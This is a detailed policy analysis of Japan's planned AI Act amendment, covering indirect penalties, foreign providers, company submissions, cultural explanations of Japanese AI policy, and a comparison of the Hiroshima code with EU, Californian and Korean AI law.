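- **Answers to government requests.** Officials could also demand reports themselves. The group wanted them to be able to collect information quickly when serious harm has happened or may happen, which goes further than Article 16.
- **Recommendations and orders.** If a provider's measures are inadequate, the government could first recommend changes and then order them.
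- **Penalties.** These would apply to breaches of the reporting duties and of orders.
- **A larger role for Japan AISI.** The group did not specify how much larger.

The first draft contained neither the separate duty to report serious harm nor the item on Japan AISI. The AISI item may matter a good deal, because officials need to know whether the present safeguards are weak before they can recommend better ones, and so far the institute has had too few staff to find out.

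### How "indirect" penalties work

The working group rejected penalties for unsafe conduct itself and proposed "indirect penalties" for companies that refuse to report or to follow government instructions. Suppose a hypothetical American company has several million users in Japan and poor filters, and a gang uses its model to shut down a group of hospitals. Under the proposal, the company could be penalized for refusing to report or to follow instructions, but not for the poor filters themselves.

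1. The company has probably failed in its duty to take safety measures. It pays no penalty for that.
2. It must report the attack to the government.
3. Officials ask for the results of its safety tests. If it refuses, it can face a penalty.
4. Officials decide that the filters are too weak and recommend stronger ones. If the company installs them, the matter ends there.
5. If it does nothing, the government orders it to act.
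6. If it disobeys the order, it can face a penalty.

A company that cooperates from step 2 on would therefore pay the state nothing, however bad the attack was. The hospitals could still sue the company, and the police could pursue the gang.

The trigger for penalties is not quite settled. In one passage the working group described penalties for ignoring a recommendation, but its list of provisions includes only reporting duties and orders. Kyodo also reported that an order would come before any penalty. It is also unclear what would happen to a company that conceals an attack. The list seems to allow a penalty for failing to report it. If the penalty applied only to refusing a request, the company would be safe from it until officials heard about the attack from someone else.

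Japanese privacy law uses the same sequence of recommendation, order and penalty, so the design is familiar to ministries and to companies' lawyers. It also avoids unfairly punishing companies for breaching a vague duty, because the government tells a company what to do before it faces a penalty. A company may also be more willing to report an incident if doing so doesn't mean admitting an offence.

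The drawback is weak deterrence. Until it receives a first recommendation, a careless provider can save money on safety and risk only its reputation and possible lawsuits. For the catastrophic risks the plan is meant to address, officials have to issue the recommendation before the harm occurs, which depends on whether they can spot weak safeguards in time. At the first meeting, someone raised emergency orders and immediate penalties for cases involving public safety. The outline rules out immediate penalties for unsafe conduct and lists no separate emergency power.

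### Foreign services

Unlike the current Act, the plan explicitly covers foreign companies. The working group reasoned that a Japanese law should apply only to services that could cause serious harm in Japan, and that providers need to be able to tell that they have duties there. It therefore proposed a threshold based on how much people in Japan use a service, above which foreign providers would be covered automatically.

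This test makes it easier for companies to know whether the duties apply to them, but it is a poor guide to which models could harm Japan. An attacker in another country could use a service with no Japanese customers to attack a Japanese power company. A developer that keeps its strongest model for its own staff would apparently fall outside the duties because it offers no service in Japan, even if that model escaped its control. When someone downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published) and runs it privately, there may be no service provider to regulate. On 28 October, members raised the problem of open-weight models whose developers are unknown, but the outline lists no specific answer.

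The other difficulty is enforcement, which members raised at the first meeting. The working group has not explained how an order would be enforced against a company with users in Japan but no staff or assets there. An earlier Kyodo report, from November, also described how to protect Japanese users if the rules cover American developers as an unsolved problem.

### What the government has not decided

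The most important gap is the capability threshold, because it determines how many companies the law covers. The EU and California both base theirs on the amount of computing used to train a model. One member thought the computing needed for a given ability would fall over time, so Japan would also need to measure what models can do. Measured ability is more relevant than computing, but testing it takes expertise, and developers need to know in advance which results would bring them under the law.

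The working group has not chosen the type of penalty or its maximum. A small fine would not address SoftBank's 2025 warning about foreign companies that weigh penalties against profits. The bill has no date either, though Jiji Press reports that the government wants to finish it early and send it to parliament. Officials planned an interim summary of their wider AI reforms for the end of 2026 and a full package around June 2027, along with a third AI Basic Plan.

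### What the companies told the panel

The six companies at the hearing on 11 November answered questions about the risks, their precautions and the rules they thought necessary. The Cabinet Office published papers from four of them and withheld those from Sakana AI and OpenAI. This is unfortunate in OpenAI's case, because Jiji Press named it as one of the two companies the drafters apparently had in mind.

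The other was Anthropic, which asked for binding rules. It told the panel that developers' voluntary efforts were not enough, and it supported clear duties and government oversight only for developers of the most advanced models. The duties would include reporting serious incidents and publishing or submitting a risk report every six months. Anthropic also wanted one evaluation and one report to be valid in every country, and it proposed that a report under the Hiroshima AI Process should count towards the legal duty. That would give the voluntary questionnaire some legal weight, but Japan would have to check the answers itself or accept them unverified.

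Google warned against rigid rules and asked the government not to impose duties that apply before a company releases its AI. If Japan wanted incident reports, Google said, it should fit them into the existing system for cyber incidents and limit them to cases such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan. Google also wanted safety standards to apply to every provider, regardless of its size, its home country or whether it published its model weights.

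SB Intuitions, SoftBank's language-model company, asked for reporting duties that go no further than their purpose requires and do not make the disclosure of trade secrets too burdensome. It also argued that a law that did not cover foreign providers and servers would put domestic companies that took precautions at a disadvantage.

Anthropic and Google disagreed most sharply over what the government should learn before anything goes wrong. Anthropic's half-yearly reports might let officials see a danger developing, whereas under Google's version they would learn mainly about damage already done. Anthropic also wanted the duties to fall on a narrow group of developers, while Google wanted standards for everyone, which would spread the burden to smaller rivals and to developers of open-weight models.

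A week later the working group adopted most of the positions the companies shared. It promised to align the rules with foreign ones, protect trade secrets, avoid duplicate paperwork and cover foreign services. It compromised on the main dispute. Its list does not include regular risk reports, but officials could demand information when serious harm is merely possible. The group also did not clearly adopt Google's position on duties before release, because it left open which duties apply at which stage. However, a provider can hardly make a model refuse to help with a biological weapon without some work before launch.

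### The proposal of February 2024

Much of this plan is older than the Act it would amend. In February 2024 four lawyers, including Keiji Tonomura and Atsushi Okada, and the legal scholar Naoto Ikegai drafted a "Basic Act for the Promotion of Responsible AI" for the Liberal Democrats' AI project team. Their slides, *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (2024), contain the duties for designated developers that the party included in its white paper that April. Tonomura, Okada and Ikegai now sit on the seven-member working group.

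The drafters based the law on eight voluntary commitments that fifteen companies had made to the US government. They turned seven into legal duties and left out the promise to develop AI to help address society's greatest challenges. Besides meeting duties on testing, security and disclosure, developers would have had to encourage outsiders to find flaws, tell people when content came from generative AI, and support research on social risks.

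The drafters justified the law with two scenarios. In one, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process offers a powerful model in Japan, and the government knows nothing about its training data or security. In the other, something goes wrong with an American or European model, and the developer deals first with authorities that have legal powers over it, so Japan gets less information and gets it later. The second scenario is a strong argument for a reporting duty even if a government trusts the company completely, because a firm in an emergency will meet its legal deadlines before its voluntary ones.

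| | 2024 proposal | 2026 amendment plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers designated by the scale and purpose of their models | Providers of highly capable services with a certain level of use in Japan |
| Safety duties | Seven listed duties, with details in industry standards | A general duty to take safety measures |
| Reports | Regular reports on compliance | Reports after serious harm and on request |
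| Inspections | Yes, after a breach or an incident | Not among the listed powers |
| Penalties | Surcharges and criminal penalties | Type and size undecided |

The 2026 plan is narrower than the 2024 draft in most respects. It drops the regular reports, which would have shown officials what precautions a developer was taking when nothing had gone wrong, and it regulates services, whereas the draft regulated developers directly. The penalties differ less than they appear to, because one of the 2024 slides also attached them to breaches of reporting duties and orders.

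The same three people were involved in the decision to do without penalties. Ikegai and Tonomura belonged to the study group whose 2025 report led to the current Act, and Okada sat on its parent council, according to the minutes of the two bodies' joint meeting in February 2025. Their membership shows that the government had a worked-out alternative available when it chose a law without penalties, but not whether the three changed their minds or accepted a compromise.

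### Looser rules elsewhere, and the question of liability

One panel is drafting duties for the most capable AI while others remove obstacles to using AI in general. Kihara asked for both in a speech on 22 October. The day the bill outline appeared, the government's Regulatory Reform Council put self-driving taxis and the use of AI in licensed professions on its agenda for a report due around May 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *規制改革推進会議、5WGで審議開始 AIの士業活用や自動運転、答申は27年5月めど* (2026).

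Three days earlier another panel, which has 12 members and is also chaired by Shishido, had begun work on the legal details. Part of its job is to review laws that reserve certain work for qualified people. 日本時事新聞 described some of the changes under discussion. An estate agent currently has to be present even when an AI reads out the required information about a property, and officials want to clarify when that is unnecessary. Two or more doctors must examine the images from public health screening, and the government is considering whether one would be enough. Under a draft principle, government and business should normally use AI wherever checks confirm that it is at least as accurate and safe as a person. People would have to know that AI was involved and be able to reach a human when they needed one.

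For services sold to the public, the panel is trying to distinguish between helping a professional and replacing one. A precedent is the justice ministry's August 2026 guidance on legal services for businesses. Under it, a tool that reviews contracts or looks up legal literature is generally acceptable if the provider hasn't designed it for disputes and takes steps against improper use. A tool that drafts a court complaint may break the law that reserves such work for lawyers.

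The panel's other subject is who pays when an AI agent makes a mistake. Its officials gave the example of a man who tells a shopping agent to buy one pair of earphones for up to ¥20,000, but the agent orders a pair for ¥50,000 and the shop accepts. The Civil Code might bind the buyer to such an order from a human assistant if the shop had good reason to believe the assistant had authority. An AI has no legal personality, so it is uncertain whose decision the order was and whether the sale is valid. The developer, the company offering the agent and the buyer may each have been careless, and officials did not say which of them should pay.

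They do want to prevent what they call a vacuum of responsibility, in which a victim can't hold anyone liable. The panel will consider activity logs, insurance, accident investigations and whether the Product Liability Act could apply. It hopes to report as early as June 2027. This work may matter more to ordinary people than the penalties, since it deals with compensation and evidence, which the 2026 amendment plan does not cover.

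Loosening some rules while tightening others is consistent with the four boxes, since a tired radiologist and a model that can attack hospitals are different problems. But faster adoption makes more of society depend on AI, so a failure in one widely used model could do more damage. The government therefore has a reason to put the narrow duties in place before the wider reforms take effect, but both are currently due at about the same time.

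### A break with soft law, or agile governance at work?

The working group presents its plan as a continuation of existing policy, writing that the policy of promoting AI need not change and that it would be wrong to regulate AI development and use as such. There is some support for this in the 2025 study group's recommendation that the government keep examining the system to deal with future risks, according to the official summary of its interim report. The working group now reports that some businesses did not cooperate with inquiries under Article 16, and the study group thought this kind of failure could justify a law. On this reading, the government tried the lighter tool, found where it failed and revised it, which is step 6 of the agile cycle.

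The other reading is that Japan has given up a principle. In November 2025 a Cabinet Office summary of the Act still presented it as a legal model for the world that reconciled innovation with risk management. Within a year the government was preparing to require companies to do things it had asked them to do voluntarily. The timing of the 2024 proposal also counts against the view that Japan learned from experience. Before the Act existed, the proposal's drafters had already identified the problem of foreign developers withholding information. By Habuka's account, the government set aside the duties they proposed partly because of politics in Washington and Tokyo.

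Agile governance describes the procedure fairly well but explains less about the reasons. A government following the cycle properly would have said in 2025 what evidence would lead it to legislate, and would have published an evaluation before legislating. The study group set no such test, and without one almost any change of policy can be called agile. The outline also does not identify the businesses that refused to cooperate or the inquiries they refused. New cyber threats and the arrival of models such as Mythos seem to have done at least as much to change officials' minds.

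The bill would change little for most companies, because they would remain under the AI Guidelines for Business, which the ministries are still revising. But the few providers above the bill's threshold could no longer lawfully refuse to answer officials' questions. The effect on safety would depend on what officials asked and whether Japan AISI could judge the answers.

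## Does Japanese culture explain the approach?

The evidence mostly favours critics who say that economics and administrative habit explain Japan's AI policy better than culture does. Some writers argue that Shinto, the cartoon robot Astro Boy and long experience with robots have led the Japanese to accept machines as companions, so they may see less need to restrain AI by law. Critics reply that government and industry promoted this picture of the country. Japanese people seem at most slightly fonder of robots than Americans are, few say they trust AI, and most want it regulated.

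### The cultural case

In *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008) set out the argument that religion makes Japan more accepting of robots, before testing it. Judaism, Christianity and Islam forbid idols and set humans apart from the rest of creation, so building a machine in human form can look like taking over God's role. Shinto grew out of animism, the belief that spirits can live in objects such as stones, and by the same reasoning a robot can have a spirit too. They add that neo-Confucian teaching, popular among the samurai, drew no line between mind and matter. A humanlike machine should therefore be less threatening to a Japanese person's sense of being special. The argument does not require many people today to believe any of this literally, only that these beliefs shaped how Japan took up modern technology.

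*The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007) summarises a similar argument that Frédéric Kaplan made in 2004. He suggested that Westerners use machines to understand themselves, as when they used the pump to explain the heart, and feel diminished whenever a machine does something only humans could do before. Japanese culture, in his account, separates the natural from the artificial less strictly, so building a humanlike machine is a good way to learn about nature.

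The best-known example comes from popular culture. Osamu Tezuka began drawing Astro Boy, a robot child who feels human emotions and fights crime, in 1951. Tezuka linked the Japanese attitude to Buddhism and described it as "no resistance, simply quiet acceptance", according to MIT Media Lab's *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not*. Gygi's *Robot Companions* explains the anthropologist Anne Allison's idea of an "animist unconscious" that lets people attribute life to manufactured objects. But Astro Boy's inventor builds him to replace a son and then rejects him, and MacDorman and his colleagues see ambivalence about machines in such stories.

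These writers set out to explain attitudes to robots. Their argument can explain AI law only if people who are comfortable with robots are also comfortable with AI, and therefore ask for fewer rules. Surveys can test both assumptions.

### Robertson on robots and the state

In *Robo sapiens japanicus* (2018), the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson studied the politics behind the friendly image of robots. According to the book's description on the reading site Babelio, she combined fieldwork with historical research and found that press releases and publicity videos made robots look far more agile and versatile than they were. One of her examples is Innovation 25, a 2007 government plan that imagined a day in 2025 for a three-generation family with a household robot. Shibe and Tebble point out in their review of the book that robotics also depends on state support. Promoters of robotics therefore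 have a reason to present robots as naturally Japanese.

Other scholars have found much the same. Sabanovic (2014) cites research that traces the idea of robots as part of Japanese culture to continuing efforts by government, industry and universities to popularise them. Gray (2026) describes work by Kovacic on how companies and officials constructed a Japanese lineage for robots. In a review of a book by Yuji Sone, The Japan Times (2017) reported that the playwright Oriza Hirata and the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro had staged plays with android actors since 2008, with generous state subsidies, and that the plays seemed to echo the official vision of harmony. Sone noticed that the androids tended to play foreign outsiders.

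Official promotion makes it risky to treat the image as independent evidence of what the public thinks. The attitude may still be real, since publicity often builds on tastes people already have. Sone also found enthusiasm among hobbyists at robot contests, which he discussed in relation to Buddhism and animism.

### Wright in the care home

For *Robots vs migrants?* (2019), James Wright spent seven months in a care home for elderly people that was introducing three kinds of robot. His later book, *Robots Won't Save Japan*, identifies them as Hug, which helps lift people; Paro, a furry robot seal that responds to touch; and Pepper, a humanoid that can lead exercises. The home had good reason to want help, because staff had to lift some residents eight times a day and 86% of staff complained of back pain.

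The robots made more work for staff, who had to move, clean and start them up, explain them to residents again and again, watch them in use and put them away, according to a passage from Wright's book in Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?*. *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* (Hundt, 2024) recounts that they also took over some of the moments with residents that staff found most meaningful, and that the home eventually returned the robots.

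One home can't show whether care robots work in general. Stanford APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* reports on a study with a much more favourable result. Wright's observations are also weak evidence about religion, because a carer who believed that Paro had a spirit could still find it a nuisance. But they do show that a country's reputation for loving robots is a poor guide to whether the people who work with them will want to keep them.

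### What people feel about robots

*A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* (Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues, 2005), an early comparison of Chinese, Dutch and Japanese participants, found the Japanese significantly more concerned about how robots would affect society. In the 2007 follow-up, 467 people from seven countries rated 14 statements from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning a more negative attitude. The statements covered interacting with robots, robots' influence on society, and robots with emotions.

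Japan was third least negative on interaction, at 1.75, behind the United States (1.49) and Britain (1.67). It was the most negative on emotions, although only the difference from Germany was statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the Japanese also worried about robots' effect on society, but Japan's average was the third least negative on that measure too. The Japanese participants did not appear especially fond of robots, even though 81 of the 135 came from online communities for fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog.

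MacDorman and his colleagues compared 479 academics at Indiana University with 237 at Osaka University, using a questionnaire and an implicit association test. The test measures how quickly people sort pictures and words when two categories share a key. Someone who sorts faster when robots and pleasant words share a key probably associates the two. The test makes it harder for people to give the answer that sounds best.

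The Japanese academics had much more experience of robots, but their attitudes were similar to the Americans'. Men made up 95% of the Japanese group, so comparing men is fairer. On a scale from −3 (strongly prefer people) to +3 (strongly prefer robots), Japanese men averaged −1.76 and American men −2.23. On the implicit test, both nationalities associated pleasant words more with humans than with robots, by the same margin. Both also associated weapons more with robots than with humans, the Americans somewhat more strongly.

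*A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern among 669 Japanese and Dutch people. The Japanese were more positive on the questionnaire, but the implicit test showed no difference. This may be because people repeat what they have heard about their own country. In earlier interviews, Japanese robotics researchers often told MacDorman's team that Shinto animism explained why Japan accepted robots, yet none admitted to believing in animism. Implicit tests have limits too, since they may pick up associations from films and news that people don't personally share.

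### What people feel about AI

Recent surveys differ on how Japanese people feel about AI. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey et al., 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting group KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Only 28% of Japanese respondents were willing to trust AI, the second-lowest share after Finland. A 2026 Ipsos poll of 32 countries found more excitement than nervousness about AI in Japan, according to PR Times' *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (2026).

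| Survey | Japan: excited | Japan: worried or nervous | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | 37% | 70% | Advanced economies: 51% and 64% |
| Ipsos | 47% | 31% | Britain: 29% and 62% |

The Ipsos result is the best recent evidence for the cultural view. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 50% of people across all 32 countries were nervous, so Japan was well below average. But excitement was far higher in neighbouring countries than in Japan, reaching 83% in China and 74% in South Korea, according to Ipsos (2026). Both countries share much of the Buddhist and Confucian heritage that is supposed to make Japan relaxed about machines. Yet both adopted binding AI rules before Japan planned its own, so enthusiasm for AI evidently does not keep a government from regulating it.

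Neither survey suggests that the Japanese public is content with few rules. Only 23% of Japanese respondents in the Melbourne study thought current laws and safeguards were adequate, while 50% disagreed and the rest were neutral. A majority in every country except India thought AI needed regulation, and most Japanese respondents had also thought so in the same team's previous survey. At least half of Japanese respondents had low confidence in their government to develop and use AI in the public interest. This weakens the argument that Japan can rely on guidance because its people trust the state to look after them.

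Across all the countries, 83% of respondents knew of no law or policy on AI where they lived, so few could have been judging the law in detail. Their answers are better evidence that they want protection in general than that they support any particular bill.

### Why the ratings are hard to compare

Part of the conflict between the two surveys comes from how researchers count answers. Gillespie and her colleagues offered five levels of worry and counted everyone from "moderately" upwards as worried. Ipsos asked whether products and services that use AI made people nervous. Someone with mild doubts might choose the middle option in the first survey and say no in the second. Gillespie's team also asked some people specifically about AI in healthcare or in personnel decisions, which may be more worrying than a phone app.

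People in different countries also use rating scales differently. Some prefer the middle of the scale to strong answers, which can change a country's rank without any difference in opinion. In the Melbourne study, Japan had one of the lowest shares of people willing to trust AI, but its average trust score, 3.5 out of 7, was the same as Germany's and France's. Although 70% of Japanese respondents were worried, their average concern about a list of specific risks was 3.1 out of 5, tied with China's for the lowest of the 47 countries.

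Wording also makes survey answers harder to compare. The Japanese terms a translator could choose for "nervous" or "worried" may differ in strength. "Robot" is even vaguer, and MacDorman's team suspected that some academics pictured laboratory equipment while others pictured a humanoid from a film. People may also judge themselves against those around them, so a Japanese person who likes robots less than their neighbours do might report a cool attitude that would count as warm in Indiana.

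Comparing answers from one country over time avoids some of these problems, because the language and habits of answering stay much the same. The share of Japanese respondents willing to rely on AI fell from 43% in 2022 to 21% in 2024, one of the largest falls among the 17 countries with figures for both years. The researchers surveyed different people each time, but translation is unlikely to explain a drop that large.

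### The rival explanations and the 2026 turn

That fall in trust is a problem for the cultural explanation. If public ease with machines kept regulation light, pressure for penalties should have grown as trust declined. But after the decline, parliament passed a law without penalties in 2025. The official reasons for acting also conflict with that explanation. In the summary of its interim report, the AI Policy Study Group listed widespread public anxiety about AI among those reasons. The business association JANE wrote that many companies were uneasy about AI's unreliable quality and that removing this unease was urgent. In a September 2025 talk on Japan's AI policy, Shoji Watanabe named Japanese caution as one cause of the country's slow AI development.

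The 2026 amendment plan covers only a few very capable services and leaves out machines meant as companions. Defenders of the cultural view could cite this in reply, but a government with no such tradition could make the same distinction.

Administrative habit explains the approach better than culture does. Ministries used to issuing guidance would choose it for AI regardless of what the public thinks of robots, and they would have more trouble getting foreign companies to follow it than domestic ones. Both predictions fit the record. Habit does not explain why the government now wants penalties, but it helps explain why they would come only as a last step.

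If policy instead follows consensus with industry, rules should go about as far as the companies consulted will accept. The study group's minutes of a September 2024 meeting (AI制度研究会, 2024) list members from Keidanren and from trade associations for software and deep learning, and Google's policy staff were among the speakers. The 2026 turn fits this explanation fairly well, since the plan spares most Japanese firms, although Anthropic and Google wanted different rules. Industry's access to the study group also doesn't prove that companies changed the result.

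If the labour shortage drives policy, we would expect the government to promote AI and loosen rules that get in its way, as it is doing. MacDorman and his colleagues noted in 2008 that some planners preferred care robots to large numbers of foreign care workers, a preference that can be explained without Shinto. But Germany and Italy also have ageing workforces, and they are subject to the EU's AI Act, which includes penalties. The labour shortage therefore explains Japan's desire for widespread AI use much better than its choice of a law without penalties.

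A country that depends on foreign AI models may hesitate to burden their suppliers, but it also has reason to demand information from them once their services become dangerous enough. This dependence explains the target of the 2026 plan better than the other theories do. But because it is consistent with both the soft law of 2025 and the penalties of 2026, it can't by itself explain why the policy changed when it did. The new cyber threats are the most likely reason for the timing.

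## Do the safety commitments differ from those under binding law?

Developers that follow the Hiroshima code promise much the same kinds of measures that the European Union, California and South Korea now require by law. The main difference is that binding rules usually specify which models they cover, how quickly a developer must act and what evidence it must hand over, whereas the Hiroshima code and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business leave most of these choices to the developer. This matters because nobody can show that a company broke a promise with no measurable content. The voluntary texts do cover more subjects, and the G7 asked developers to publish more than the EU asks them to.

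### What is in force in December 2026

EU rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models already on sale in August 2025 have a further year (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

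The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, has started to use its powers. On 24 August, it sent providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for the most capable models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), slightly more than Japan AISI had in March.

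The EU delays that critics and companies have argued about mostly concern other parts of the AI Act. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments. It postpones some duties and simplifies others for smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. It mainly benefits companies whose AI the EU classes as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applications. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU asks too much of such systems and that the Omnibus mainly provided more time. The Omnibus also bans AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, starting this month, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

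SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts that the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, but 日本時事新聞 reported that Japanese officials still listed it among the foreign laws with penalties in a comparison they prepared for November's working group.

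South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The science ministry promised to delay fines for at least a year, so they will probably have little effect before 2027. Japan's own legal duties are still only outlined.

### The texts side by side

The EU column combines the AI Act, which creates the duties, with a code of practice that details how developers can meet them. Rows from the Act use "shall", while rows from the code use "will" for what its signatories promise to do. The Korean column covers only the Korean Act's safety duties for the largest models, and "shall" there translates the usual Korean verb form for a legal duty.

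| | Hiroshima code, reproduced in Japan's guidelines | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of "the most advanced AI systems", with no numerical line | Models above 10²⁵ operations, by presumption, and others the Commission designates | Models above 10²⁶ operations. Most duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations that meet further conditions |
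| Risk assessment before release | Tests "should" take place, in particular before release | Providers "shall" evaluate models and "will" complete a full assessment before release | Large developers "shall" follow their own published framework and summarise their assessments | Companies "shall" identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life |
| Testing by outsiders | Part of the "appropriate measures" developers are called on to take | Signatories "will ensure" it, with two exceptions | Not required, but large developers "shall" disclose how far outsiders were involved | Not required |
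| Security of model weights | Developers "should" store them in an "appropriately secure environment" | Providers "shall" ensure adequate cybersecurity and "will" define which attackers they defend against | Large developers "shall" publish and follow their approach | No separate duty |
| Incident reporting | Developers "should" share information with authorities "as appropriate", with no deadline | Providers "shall" report "without undue delay". The code sets 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Developers "shall" report within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Companies "shall" set up a system to monitor and respond to incidents. The Act sets no deadline in days |
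| Publication | Developers "should" publish a report on every significant new release | Signatories "will" publish summaries, but only where needed to deal with systemic risk | Developers "shall" publish a report on each new model | Results go to the ministry |
| Power to stop a release | None | The Commission can restrict access to the EU market | None | The minister can order a company to stop or correct a breach |
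| Maximum penalty | None | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

The column does not include "encouraged", the weakest verb in the Hiroshima code, because the G7 used it mostly for subjects that these rows do not cover.

California's SB 53 also "encouraged, but not required" developers to report incidents involving models below its threshold (AGORA's archive copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). One statute can therefore combine binding duties for a few models with a request to everyone else, which is roughly what Japan now plans.

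### Similar promises

The safety commitments most closely match binding law in the risks they cover. The G7, the EU and California all want developers to consider whether a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or carry out a serious cyberattack. All three also address models escaping human control, though the G7 mentioned only the narrower danger of models that copy themselves or train other models.

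Under each of the texts, developers should also manage risk throughout a model's life, protect its weights from thieves and insiders, and record what they do. A developer that took the Hiroshima code seriously would already have much of the staff and paperwork it needs to comply in the EU and California.

The G7's Hiroshima code and the binding laws in the EU and California also share a weakness, which is that none of them specifies how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to hold it back. Under the Hiroshima code, the developer can call the remaining risk reasonable and go ahead.

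The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers that sign it to set measurable levels of capability in advance and explain which they consider acceptable. If a model exceeds the acceptable level, after allowing for a safety margin, the developer must improve the safeguards and assess the model again before release. The developer still chooses the level, but it must justify to the AI Office any change it makes after seeing the results.

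California's SB 53 also lets large developers set their own thresholds. A large developer "shall write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the state can punish it for breaking that framework. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* points out that the law sets no fixed testing regime and doesn't require a "kill switch", a way of shutting a model down. SB 53 is probably the closest binding equivalent to the Hiroshima approach, because companies write most of the promises and the state enforces them. A predictable flaw is that a company that cautiously promises a lot takes on more liability than one that promises little.

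### Thresholds, deadlines and evidence

The numerical thresholds make it easy to tell who has duties. EU providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the relevant threshold, or of learning that it will, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*. The Hiroshima code requires no similar notice, so a government may not know which models its developers consider advanced.

Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and Japanese officials have doubted its value since 2025. To address this, California requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. This makes agile governance part of a statute and weakens the claim that binding law can't keep up with technology, though legislators would still have to act on the advice for the definitions to change.

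Deadlines are the clearest addition, but they apply only to events that count as incidents. If a criminal group steals a model's weights and nobody is hurt, a developer that signed the EU code has five days from learning of its model's involvement to send a first report. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. In California, the developer would normally not have to report the same theft, because a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury.

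Legislators left that gap deliberately. They narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. A Japanese duty to report only "serious harm" could leave the same gap, although the government would also be able to ask questions when harm was merely possible. Under the Hiroshima code, the developer decides whether it is appropriate to tell the authorities about the theft.

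Evidence separates the EU from the others. Before or at release, a signatory gives the AI Office a report that explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable. The report includes:

- the results of all relevant tests and how the developer ran them
- at least five random samples of what went into and came out of the model in each relevant test
- any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers
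- the conditions under which the developer's reasoning would no longer hold.

Signatories update the report for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Anthropic proposed the same interval to Japan's working group. Because a hurried test proves little, the code treats at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. Evaluators should also have access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. By contrast, a company can complete the Hiroshima questionnaire without showing anyone any test results.

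Under the EU code, a developer can skip outside testing only if the new model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether to release the model. The AI Act's list of duties for these models does not mention outside evaluators. *Article 55* of the Act requires providers that have not signed the code to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Refusing to sign therefore does not exempt them from the Act, but it could make the comparison in the table less favourable to the EU. As of January 2026, Meta and the large Chinese developers had declined to sign.

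Binding texts can be vague too. Article 55 requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, which is hardly more precise than the G7's "appropriately secure". *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) examined more than 40 laws, standards and guidelines and concluded that organisations get detailed instructions on how to structure a risk assessment but too little practical guidance on how to carry one out. The difference is that the AI Office can ask a developer what it did, judge whether that was adequate and propose a fine, whereas no one has that role under the Hiroshima code.

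The binding regimes also give more protection to staff who report problems than the G7 code, which leaves out whistleblowers. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a specific and substantial danger, and the EU's AI Office has opened a reporting tool for whistleblowers.

### Where the voluntary texts are broader

California's law covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. It does not cover bias in hiring or leaks of personal data. The G7's Hiroshima code covers both, along with watermarks, disinformation, copyright, safety research, and AI for climate, health and education. Japan's AI Guidelines for Business also give tasks to companies that only build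 on or use someone else's model.

Under the voluntary approach, a developer can also treat a small but unusually capable model as advanced, even if it falls below every computing threshold. The EU can designate such a model, but California cannot do so unless its legislature changes the law.

Some of this extra breadth disappears when the comparison includes the rest of EU law. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists duties for every provider of a general-purpose model, including a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Other parts of the Act cover labels for AI-generated content and discrimination in high-risk uses. The commitments that still lack a binding counterpart are mainly those to prioritize safety research and the world's biggest problems, and a developer's failure to keep these two would be the hardest to prove.

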